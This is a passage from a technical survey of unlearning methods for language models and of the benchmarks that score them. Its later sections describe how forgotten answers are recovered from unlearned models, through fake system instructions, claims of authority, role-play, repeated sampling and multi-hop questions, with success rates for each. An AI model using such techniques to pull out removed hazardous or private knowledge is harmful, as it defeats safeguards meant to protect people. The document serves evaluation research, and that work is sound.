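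AltPO trains the model to state falsehoods. A model trained on a single false answer per question may repeat that answer with confidence, so Mekala and colleagues sample several and spread the probability among them. The loss doesn't compare the resulting spread with the retrained reference model's guesses. If the reference model ranked Norwegian towns first and the invented answers were all Danish towns, AltPO would teach the wrong pattern.

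### Learning rate, retain weight and stopping point

Gradient ascent is very sensitive to the *learning rate*, the size of each training step. If the rate is too high, the model repeats words or loses unrelated knowledge, and if it is too low, the model still gives the old answer. A rate that works on one dataset may be far too high on another. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) cut the starting rate for gradient difference and some related methods to a tenth of its TOFU value before running them on RWKU, a benchmark about real, famous people. To deal with this sensitivity, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a variant of gradient difference that sets the rate automatically.

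Raising the retain weight protects utility and can also improve forgetting, up to a point. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0 to 5 while using NPO to forget 10% of TOFU, utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of about 2 and then declined. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the ordinary form of an answer, so the model writes a normal sentence with the wrong facts, much as the retrained reference would. The best weight grew with the size of the forget set, and they used 5 to forget half of the data and 12 to forget 90%. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a balancing weight for gradient difference a hundred times smaller on MUSE's books than on its news articles.

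The stopping point matters most for gradient ascent. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of the TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then collapsed, and they found no pattern that would predict the best stopping point on other tasks. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' gradient ascent runs stopped too early on 1% of the authors, where utility was intact but the true answers still had an average probability of 0.48, and too late on 5%, where the answers were gone but utility had fallen to 0.008. NPO levels off after several passes through the data, so the exact stopping point matters less. Even so, Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at the pass where each reached its best forget quality. A developer without a retrained reference can't compute forget quality, so can't choose the stopping point that way.

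BLADE, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' own method, uses a loss that raises the model's uncertainty about each forget-set token up to a chosen level, after which that token contributes no gradient. This level is the same for every token, but the retrained reference model's uncertainty will vary from token to token.

These settings interact, so a fair comparison requires tuning them for every method. *EvoMU* (2026) searched over SimNPO's learning rate, β, retain weight and number of passes to get a strong baseline.

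### How the methods rank

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built a common software framework for such tests and ranked SimNPO first of eight methods, but warned about the ranking procedure. Two later comparisons used the framework on TOFU. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter one. The table gives their results for removing 10% of the authors. The composite score combines utility with low answer probability and low overlap in wording. RMU, which works on hidden states, is included only for comparison.

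| Method | Forget quality, 3B model (Gupta and colleagues) | Probability of true answer, 1B model (Toufikuzzaman and colleagues) | Utility, 1B model | Composite score, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Gradient ascent | – | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | – | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| SimNPO | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
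| AltPO | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| RMU | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| BLADE | – | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

SimNPO ranks near the top of one comparison and near the bottom of the other. Li and colleagues also ranked it last among the methods they tested on 10% of TOFU, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found it the best of the existing methods on MUSE's books. An answer probability of 0.84 suggests that the run barely changed the model, so the settings are the most likely explanation for the disagreement, although the studies also measured different things.

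The composite score is also flawed because it can reward a model for forgetting more than the retrained reference does. BLADE scores 0.80 and the reference 0.68 because BLADE lowers the probability of the true answers to 0.01, while the reference gives them 0.12. This is over-forgetting if the aim is to match the reference.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two methods that change the prompt instead of the model's weights. In-context unlearning (ICUL) puts worked examples before the user's question, with a wrong answer to the forget-set question and right answers to retained ones. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) learns a short series of vectors and puts them before the question. As the forget set grew from 1% to 10% of the authors, forget quality fell from 0.41 to 0.006 for ICUL and from 0.27 to 0.001 for SPUL.

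All these results come from plain questions. Gupta and colleagues used trickier questions to recover much of the removed information from models trained with NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. Even on plain questions, Shkabrii and colleagues consider rankings unreliable when they rest on one saved model per method, because the rule for choosing that model changes which method comes out ahead. They instead compare the whole trade-off between forgetting and utility across eight test settings, and their own method, which acts on the final hidden states, has the best average. The studies agree that plain gradient ascent is usable only on the smallest forget sets. The order of NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference changes with the benchmark and the tuning, so a developer would have to compare them on the data in question.

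## Methods that change internal representations or selected parameters

The methods described so far calculate the forget loss from the model's answers, without specifying which internal changes should produce different answers. A developer can also directly change the hidden states that lead to an answer, or choose in advance which weights training may change. Both approaches target the stored knowledge, but they do not always remove more of it than training on answers does.

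### RMU

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in 2024. They published it with WMDP, a benchmark of four-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, on which guessing scores 25%. The method has four steps:

1. Choose one layer, and draw a random direction u of length one, which stays fixed throughout training.
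2. Run forget text through the model and push the hidden state at every token in that layer towards c·u, where the number c sets how far out the target lies.
3. Run retain text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and penalise any difference between their hidden states.
4. Update the weights of only a few layers, at and just below the chosen one.

The loss is

loss = mean of ‖h − c·u‖² over forget tokens + λ × mean of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain tokens

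where h is the hidden state in the model under training, h₀ is the frozen copy's hidden state for the same token, and ‖·‖² is squared length. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss can't fall below zero. It also needs only text about the subject, with no questions or answers.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 1) when the model is about to write "Bergen" and (−3, 1) when it is about to write "Oslo". If unlearning moves both states toward a target of (0, 6), they reach (1.5, 3.5) and (−1.5, 3.5) halfway and become identical at the target. Later layers then cannot distinguish the two cities from the state at that position.

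The direction is random so that it carries no meaning of its own. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how closely a random direction can line up with the direction of any given concept. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the chance that the cosine between the two is above 0.05 or below −0.05 is at most about 1.2%. The direction also has to stay fixed, because drawing a new one at every update would push the states in unrelated directions and leave them close to where they started.

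The method works well on WMDP by the usual scores. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying it to Zephyr-7B reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 28.6%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.1% to 56.5%.

### Side effects of the target

Huu-Tien and colleagues tested a variant of RMU whose target carries a meaning. It pushes each forget state towards h₀ + c·w, its original position plus a multiple of a concept direction w. To find w for truthfulness, they trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones and used the probe's weights as w.

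They applied this method to Zephyr-7B, with biology and cybersecurity texts as the forget set. Accuracy on the single-answer questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, compared with 38.4% for a random direction. The probe was trained on half of the benchmark's questions, so some of this gain may not carry over to other tests. A direction from negative towards positive sentiment had a larger effect. The model labelled 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 13.3% originally and 16.8% with a random direction.

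WMDP accuracy fell to 28.2% and 26.5% in these two runs, close to the 25–26% from random directions, and MMLU was only about a point lower than with random directions. A developer who checked only these two scores would see little difference between the models, although one of them misreads reviews unrelated to the forget set. Huu-Tien and colleagues consider the effect a risk if misused and a possible tool for shaping behaviour.

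They also tried deleting the component along w instead of adding to it, which resembles closed-form linear erasure but involves training. When w was a random direction, the model kept most of its hazardous knowledge because that direction held almost no information, and its WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 50.2%. Deleting the truthfulness direction lowered the WMDP score to 32.9%, but it also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 26.1%.

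Even a random target causes damage close to the forgotten subject. Ling and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, after RMU, which pigment makes plants green. It answered "chlorophyll" to the plain question, but "This is a saaaa" when a preface mentioned terms such as "biosecurity". They tested this more widely by placing a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scoring only the MMLU answer. The original model got 55.9% right and the RMU model 29.5%, barely better than guessing.

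Their explanation is that RMU moves hidden states away from the hazardous knowledge without controlling where they land, so the later layers receive states unlike any they learned to process. RA² (retain-anchored attraction) gives them a familiar destination. During training it keeps 5,000 reference points, called anchors, taken from hidden states on retain text. For each forget token it finds the three nearest anchors and pulls the state towards them, with the nearest counting most:

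forget loss = Σ αⱼ × (1 − cos(h, rⱼ))

Here rⱼ is an anchor, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. A retain loss keeps the next layer's states on retain text close to their original values.

RA² raised accuracy on the mixed questions to 42.2%, with about the same level of forgetting (29.8% on WMDP biology) and the same MMLU score as RMU. That accuracy was still about a quarter below the original model's. To test whether the direction of the push was responsible, Ling and colleagues reversed its sign and changed nothing else. Forgetting and ordinary MMLU accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the mixed questions dropped from 43.0% in the matching run to 24.0%. The advantage over RMU was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where RA² scored 50.6%, RMU 44.5% and the original model 73.0%.

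### Choosing the layer for each input

RMU and most of its variants use one layer for the whole forget set. Adaptive RMU scales the target to the length of each original hidden state, and LUNAR pushes states towards those that lead to refusals, but both fix the layer in advance. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether one layer is enough, using a model trained on all of TOFU and a reference model trained without the forget set.

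For each token of a forgotten answer, they ran the same words through both models, copied one hidden state from the full model into the reference at the same layer, and let the reference predict the token. The reference alone predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, presumably because much of any answer is ordinary grammar. With the copied state, it predicted all of them. A copy at the last layer would succeed almost by construction, so the earliest layer at which copying works is more informative. That layer varied widely between inputs. Until that point the full model is still computing the answer. The remaining layers mostly convert it into words, which the reference can do just as well.

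A developer usually has no such reference, so TULIP estimates the layer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to see which token would win at that point. TULIP picks the earliest layer from which the correct token stays on top through all later layers. There it minimises

forget loss = cos²(h, w)

where w is the vector that the output layer uses to score the correct token. If "Bergen" takes the lead at layer 18 in one sentence and at layer 25 in another, TULIP acts at a different depth in each. A retain loss keeps hidden states on retain text near their original values in every layer.

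Kim and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for LUNAR and 0.04 for RMU, and its utility was at least as high as theirs. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LUNAR had a higher forget quality than TULIP (0.37 compared with 0.16) but lower utility. RMU scored 0.10 in that test and 0.58 in Gupta and colleagues' test at the same model size, so tuning again matters a great deal.

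The loss also removes only what the output layer could decode from the state at that point, so the state may still encode Marwick's birthplace along other directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

RMU moves the whole hidden state without identifying which part of it concerns the forget set. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate the parts. It is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen language model. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, none below zero and most of them exactly zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up directions:

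rebuilt h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt state plus a penalty on the sum of the z values, which keeps most of them at zero. Each direction d is then a candidate feature, and its z measures how active it is. The list can be much longer than the hidden state, so in principle it can separate features that superposition has packed together.

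To unlearn a subject, the developer looks for features that are active on forget text and mostly inactive elsewhere, and suppresses them while the model runs:

new h = h − α × (sum of zd over the selected features)

Setting α to 1 cancels the selected features, and a larger value pushes the state past zero. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) studied a feature of a small Gemma model that responded to text about evolution and natural selection. Setting this feature to zero did not noticeably change the model's answer to a related WMDP question, so cancelling a feature may not be enough. Randomly chosen features either caused no unlearning or did a lot of damage elsewhere, while features related to biology produced substantial unlearning with few side effects.

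Even a well-chosen feature is sometimes active in harmless text. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) therefore compares two guardrails. The static one intervenes whenever a listed feature is active on any token, while the dynamic one scores the whole input first and intervenes only above a threshold. The paper proves that the dynamic guardrail catches as many forget inputs and disturbs fewer retain inputs, provided that some retain inputs and no forget inputs score between zero and the threshold. If listed features are active in 30 of 100 retain inputs but 25 of those score below the threshold, the dynamic guardrail intervenes on five instead of 30. The condition on forget inputs may fail if someone words a request to look harmless enough to score below the threshold.

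Knowledge of a single person is much harder to isolate than knowledge of biology. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) trace part of the difficulty to the rebuilding error that an autoencoder is trained to minimize. Suppose the state after Marwick's name contains "novelist" at strength 3, "Norway" at strength 2 and "this particular author" at strength 0.5, along directions at right angles. Leaving out a feature adds the square of its strength to the error, so omitting "novelist" adds 9 and omitting "this particular author" adds only 0.25. An autoencoder with limited room will therefore learn the broad features first. On a Qwen model, they removed the three strongest directions in background text from forget text. Those background directions had 329 times as much variance as the three strongest directions that remained in the forget text.

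SCALPEL adds a contrastive loss that trains the autoencoder to give similar codes to reworded texts about the same author and different codes to text from the retain set. It then scores each feature by its average activity on the author's texts divided by its average activity on the background. The top five features per author scored about 1.9 on average with an ordinary autoencoder and 24.5 with SCALPEL.

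While tuning the methods on TOFU, Zehavi and colleagues measured forgetting and damage together by subtracting the average probability of true answers about forgotten authors from the average for authors to be kept. The table gives each method's best margin.

| Method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
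| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |

The contrastive training makes autoencoders competitive with methods that change the weights, at least on small models. But the margin, like the composite score on TOFU, rewards over-forgetting.

The filter suppresses the selected features each time they appear but removes nothing from the weights, and Zehavi and colleagues state that the stored knowledge remains. Authors can also share features, so suppressing one author's features may affect another author.

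### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

A permanent change has to alter the weights, and it seems natural to alter the ones that hold the fact. Much of this work looks in the MLPs. An MLP's output is a weighted sum

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

in which the *value vectors* v are fixed rows of a weight matrix and the coefficients m depend on the current hidden state. If one value vector pushes the hidden state towards "Bergen" whenever Marwick's name comes up, changing that vector should remove the association at its source. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found vectors tied to hundreds of concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed them, while damaging the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract.

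Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at ICML 2025) that it matters how one locates the parameters to change. A common method, causal tracing, swaps internal values between runs on intact and corrupted questions to see which components most affect the answer. They suspected that this mostly finds the components that turn a stored fact into an answer, so a differently worded question could still reach the fact by another route. They looked instead for the earlier layers that supply the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these layers by training linear probes on each layer and noting where accuracy rose sharply.

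Researchers trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either the components identified by causal tracing or the layers that supply the facts. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half of those athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the fact-supplying layers. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes on early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly.

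The relearning result comes from a single task. When all the athletes in the forget set played the same sport, the model could infer the answer for the second half from the first. On a more varied set of facts, no edited model relearned much. Guo and colleagues also replaced facts with false ones instead of only removing them, and replacement may be easier to make last than removal.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the underlying assumption more directly. They used three existing methods to find the relevant value vectors in models trained on TOFU, and restricted NPO to the top 10% from each method. On both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, restricting it to a random 10% instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

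Those methods might have found the wrong parameters, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the forget set was stored. They trained a model on the retain set, froze everything except a random 10% of the value vectors, and trained those on the forget set. Then they unlearned the forget set by updating either the vectors that stored it or a different random 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, they found no significant difference between the two choices. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, the area under the curve of forgetting against retention was 0.619 for the storage vectors and 0.625 for the others.

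The network adds together the contributions of its value vectors, which suggests how this can happen. If one vector adds 2 in the direction of "Bergen", training can set that contribution to zero or make another vector add −2. Both changes produce the same answers, but the second leaves the original vector in the weights, and a later change to the vector cancelling it could restore its effect. Lee and colleagues judged success by what the models could still reproduce, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of removal would last longer.

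In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the targeted information. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to retain, and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. To score a method's precision, they took a random weight from the forget groups' share and another from outside it, and calculated the probability that the first weight's change was the stronger sign of belonging to that share. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

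In the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed email addresses well but scored 0.515, so it hardly targeted the storage weights. Plain gradient difference, restricted to the correct weights, scored 0.915. It suppressed the addresses about as well as SimNPO and reduced utility less. Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on details of other invented people and prompted for each forgotten address 200 times. The restricted method leaked the fewest addresses, but it leaked about as much as SimNPO on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

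The experiment gives some support to Guo and colleagues, but it changes the loss as well as the location, and it lacks the random region of equal size that made Lee and colleagues' test informative. Both testbeds also forced the facts into chosen weights, whereas ordinary training may spread them much more widely. The evidence so far suggests that location has little effect on whether a model stops answering but may affect whether the answer later returns.

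### Which method suits which task

RMU suits a broad hazardous subject for which the developer has documents but no list of facts. It is also quick, taking Ling and colleagues under two minutes of training on Zephyr-7B, but fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. RA² took about five minutes and is the better choice if the model must still answer harmless questions near the subject. Neither method suits a demand to erase particular data. Ling and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell that MUSE's books had been in the training data, using a score where zero matches the retrained reference. The original model scored −57.5, RMU −61.9 and RA² −58.0, so neither method removed the evidence that the model had been trained on the books.

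For separate facts with known answers, such as Marwick's birthplace, TULIP has the stronger results, though they vary between models. A sparse-autoencoder filter suits a company that keeps its weights private, because staff can inspect the filter, adjust its strength or switch it off without retraining the language model. The case for localisation is strongest when someone is releasing the weights and needs a permanent change, but the right location is hard to find. Guo and colleagues worked it out by hand for each dataset, and the automatic methods that Lee and colleagues tested did no better than chance. A developer who is still training the model can avoid the search by deciding in advance where to store sensitive data, as in selective gradient masking.

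## Benchmark scores and what reworded questions still recover

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from three benchmarks, which are fixed collections of data, questions and scoring rules. A model can score well on them and still give an answer it was meant to forget when someone rewords the question or repeats it many times. It is harder to measure how often this happens than it appears from the headline figures, because a model that never learned a fact will sometimes guess it.

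### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed *TOFU* so that they would know the only source of the information a model had to forget. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write all 4,000 questions and answers. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers fixed details such as birthplace, birth year and genre in advance.

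TOFU scores written answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model repeats in the same order. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.36 on questions about the invented authors before it had seen anything about them, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. The 0.36 presumably comes from words that almost any answer would share with the question, so successful removal should not bring the score to zero.

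TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three sets of questions. The score is near zero if any one of the nine is. Kim and colleagues instead average only ROUGE-L over the three sets, so utility scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

MUSE uses real text, either the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. It tests forgetting by checking whether the model can continue a passage word for word or answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. For the novels, the retain set is fan pages, so the model has to forget the books but keep what other people wrote about them.

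WMDP has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The forget texts are biomedical papers for biology and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. WMDP has no reference model retrained without those texts, so researchers aim for 25%, the score expected from guessing. A retrained model might score higher by ruling out implausible options, and a broken model that always picks the same letter would also score about 25%.

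Dorna and colleagues used their OpenUnlearning framework to test measures of unlearning as well as methods. They found no measure that was both faithful (it tracks whether the knowledge is there) and robust (later changes to the model can't easily distort it). *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) does the same for models that also process images. Dorna and colleagues also released reference models for TOFU, so others don't have to retrain them. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) uses these models to score a series of deletion requests. It measures forget quality on all the requests together, so the score drops if an early deletion is later reversed.

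### How TOFU computes forget quality

For each question in the forget set, GPT-4 wrote a reworded version of the true answer and five false answers in the same form. The *truth ratio* compares their probabilities:

truth ratio = (average of p(false answer)^(1/n) over the five) ÷ p(reworded true answer)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in each answer, and the power 1/n keeps long answers from scoring low just because of their length. Maini and colleagues used a reworded answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence used in training.

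Suppose that, after length adjustment, the original model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "Lena Marwick comes from Bergen" and an average of 0.20 to five versions of the sentence that name other cities. The truth ratio is 0.25. A retrained reference model that doesn't strongly favor any of the cities might assign 0.40 and 0.36, for a ratio of 0.90.

The benchmark computes this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two lists. Let F(x) be the share of questions whose truth ratio is x or lower. The test finds the largest gap between the two models' curves:

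D = largest value of |F_unlearned(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same distribution. The p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a Llama 2 model that had learned all the authors, compared with a reference model that had never seen 10% of them. In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the smallest forget set.

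A low p-value is good evidence that two models differ, but a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. With few questions, the test can miss a large difference. The smallest forget set has 40 questions, so the gap is always a multiple of 1/40, and each possible gap has a fixed p-value.

| Largest gap between the curves | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| 3 of 40 questions | 0.9999 |
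| 5 of 40 | 0.92 |
| 6 of 40 | 0.77 |
| 9 of 40 | 0.27 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.054 |
| 13 of 40 | 0.029 |

A model that matches the reference on 28 of 40 questions but still strongly prefers the true answer on the other 12 would pass at the usual threshold of 0.05 with 30% of the facts intact. With 400 questions, the largest gap that passes is 38 questions, or 9.5%. A gap of one in eight scores 0.92 on 40 questions but about 0.004 on 400, so forget quality also can't be compared directly between small and large forget sets.

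The calculation treats the 40 questions as independent, although they concern only two authors. The test also ignores which question produced which ratio. If the reference model happens to favour the right answer on five questions, an unlearned model could favour it on five different questions whose answers it still retains, and the two curves would look the same. To support a claim of equality, a researcher would have to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and show that the data rule out a larger one, which 40 questions are rarely enough to do.

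Forget quality also compares probabilities only for prepared answers, and the original sentence that the model learned isn't among them.

### High forget quality, high recovery

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested whether a high forget quality score means that the forgotten answers can no longer be recovered. Four of the six methods they had compared on Llama-3.2-3B change the model's weights. For those four, they tried to recover the answers to the 40 questions in the smallest forget set.

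A second language model, which had not been trained on TOFU, wrote the adversarial questions. If a question failed, the system reworded it and tried again. The questions took eight forms, including role-play, claims of authority, fake system instructions, hypothetical framings and texts to complete. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

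| Method | Forget quality | Gap implied by that score | Utility | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 3 of 40 | 0.497 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 5 of 40 | 0.500 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 5 of 40 | 0.484 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 6 of 40 | 0.495 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 8 of 40 | 0.445 | – |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 9 of 40 | 0.228 | – |

Without unlearning, the same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the four methods prevented 3 to 15 recoveries per 100 attempts. Fake system instructions and claims of authority worked best, succeeding 82.5% to 90% of the time against every method. Multiple-choice questions worked worst, at 45% to 50% against the three preference-based methods and 70% against RMU. Completion attacks worked unusually well against RMU, at 95%.

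Gupta and colleagues did not score a model that had never learned about the two authors, so the recovery rate after perfect removal is unknown. It would probably be well above zero, because some answers can be guessed. In their main example of a recovery, the SimNPO model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could guess from the name. Another question asks for an author's gender, which a model could also guess.

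The judge's errors add to the problem. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a wrong answer as a recovery. One of these replies gave an author's parents entirely wrong jobs but scored 0.739 with the same sentence form as the true answer. In the third, the judge missed a correct disclosure, scoring it 0.190, just under the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies can't establish an error rate, but a retrained reference model would also produce fluent sentences with wrong facts, and this judge would count some of those as leaks. The judge's scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L (0.924 across 1,280 replies), but this is limited evidence of accuracy because a wrong answer in the right form also shares most of its words with the reference answer.

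The estimated share of recoverable knowledge that NPO left in place depends on the missing score for a never-trained model. If that score were 17%, the share would be about 79%, since (72.8 − 17) ÷ (87.5 − 17) is 0.79. With a score of 50%, the share would be 61%, and with 70% it would be only 16%.

Some of the recovery is certainly real. One NPO reply reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how an author's style had been shaped by his father's art and his mother's sociology. The four models also tended to leak on different questions, and the correlations between their scores were at most 0.29. This suggests that most recoveries were not easy guesses, since those should succeed on the same questions for every model, although random errors by the judge would also weaken the correlations.

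Clever wording may not explain why the answers could be recovered. The questions that Gupta and colleagues call "direct" ask for the fact with almost no disguise, and they succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Gupta and colleagues give no recovery rate for the plain TOFU questions with the same judge. Part of the contrast between high forget quality and high recovery may therefore arise because forget quality is measured from the model's probabilities and recovery from its text.

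The same problem affects Gupta and colleagues' multilingual result. They translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) did. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. The questions were plain and success was measured differently, so the 2.95% can't be compared with the 72.8% to 84.3%. ROUGE-L also depends on shared words, so it would miss a correct answer written in a different script from the reference. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the original model could answer in each language. In Lizzo and Heck's experiment, removal did fail in Hindi script.

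### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmark scores for written answers come from *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually sample instead. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what this difference hides. If each answer gets a leakage score S between 0 and 1, then

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

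which is the score of the most revealing of k answers. When each score is either 0 or 1, leak@k is the chance that at least one answer leaks. To estimate it for one question, they sampled n = 200 answers, counted the number c that leaked, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 4 of 200 answers name Bergen, a single answer leaks 2% of the time, but a set of 64 leaks 79% of the time.

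On TOFU, the researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 10% of the benchmark's fictional authors. Another model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Unlike Gupta and colleagues, the researchers also scored the retrained reference model.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
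| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The reference model was never trained on the authors, yet 62% of the questions produced at least one "leak" in 128 answers. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that a model has retained anything about them. The relevant measure is how far the curve is above the reference's. At 128 answers, NPO closes just over half of the gap between the original model and the reference, and gradient difference closes about a fifth. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, is below the reference.

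Reisizadeh and colleagues read the results more severely, as evidence that nearly all current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. That reading suits a developer who wants the facts removed whatever their source, which is also the aim of the team's own method, RULE. In each round, RULE samples answers from the model, identifies those that leak the facts, adds them to the forget set, and trains against them as well. It did not lower performance on the retained authors, but its score of 0.041 is far below the retrained reference's 0.622, so RULE over-forgets by that standard.

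On MUSE's news questions, a model can appear to leak an article it was never trained on. One question gives the old number of a Polish bus route and asks for the new one. The retrained reference model, which was trained without the article, gave the right number in one of 64 answers. On this benchmark, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128, close to the original model's 0.97.

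Repeated sampling needs even more care on WMDP because the questions are multiple-choice. Random guessing among four options gets a question right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also asked for free-form answers, and RMU still leaked more as the number of samples grew. NPO stayed at 26% however many samples they took. When they added a fifth option meaning "I don't know", the NPO model chose it over 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

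Leakage depended mainly on *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, with p at 0.2, sampling extra answers revealed almost nothing new, even at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely). A company that hosts its own model can keep p low, but anyone who has the weights can set it to 1.

### Reaching a fact by another route

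Someone who can't get an answer by asking directly may get it by asking about related facts. A model might no longer name a novel's author when given the title, but still name her when the question mentions only the main character. To answer this *multi-hop* question, the model has to connect the character to the book and the book to the author.

Writing good test questions by hand is expensive, and WMDP cost its makers more than $200,000. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate such questions automatically. They start from a name, such as Stephen King, and ask the model what it knows about him before any unlearning. They turn the replies into simple links (person, relation, thing) and ask about each new thing in turn, following fewer links at each step to limit the network's size. They then write questions that follow paths of one, two or three links, or that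 replace a name with an alias. They keep a question only if the original model answers it correctly.

Shah and colleagues applied this to 12 methods and variants, including gradient ascent, NPO and in-context unlearning. The one-link questions covered about 78% of those in RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, and produced much the same ranking of methods. Multi-hop and alias questions exposed failures that the one-link questions missed. The models' hidden states showed that one-link questions mostly depend on one dominant route through the network, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions often use other routes that stay intact.

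These tests have no retrained model for comparison, because pretraining one without text about Stephen King is expensive. Shah and colleagues instead query the original model to decide which links should be removed along with King. A model trained without any text about King might still connect a character to his name through articles about a film, and a correct multi-hop answer can't show whether the unlearned model made the connection that way.

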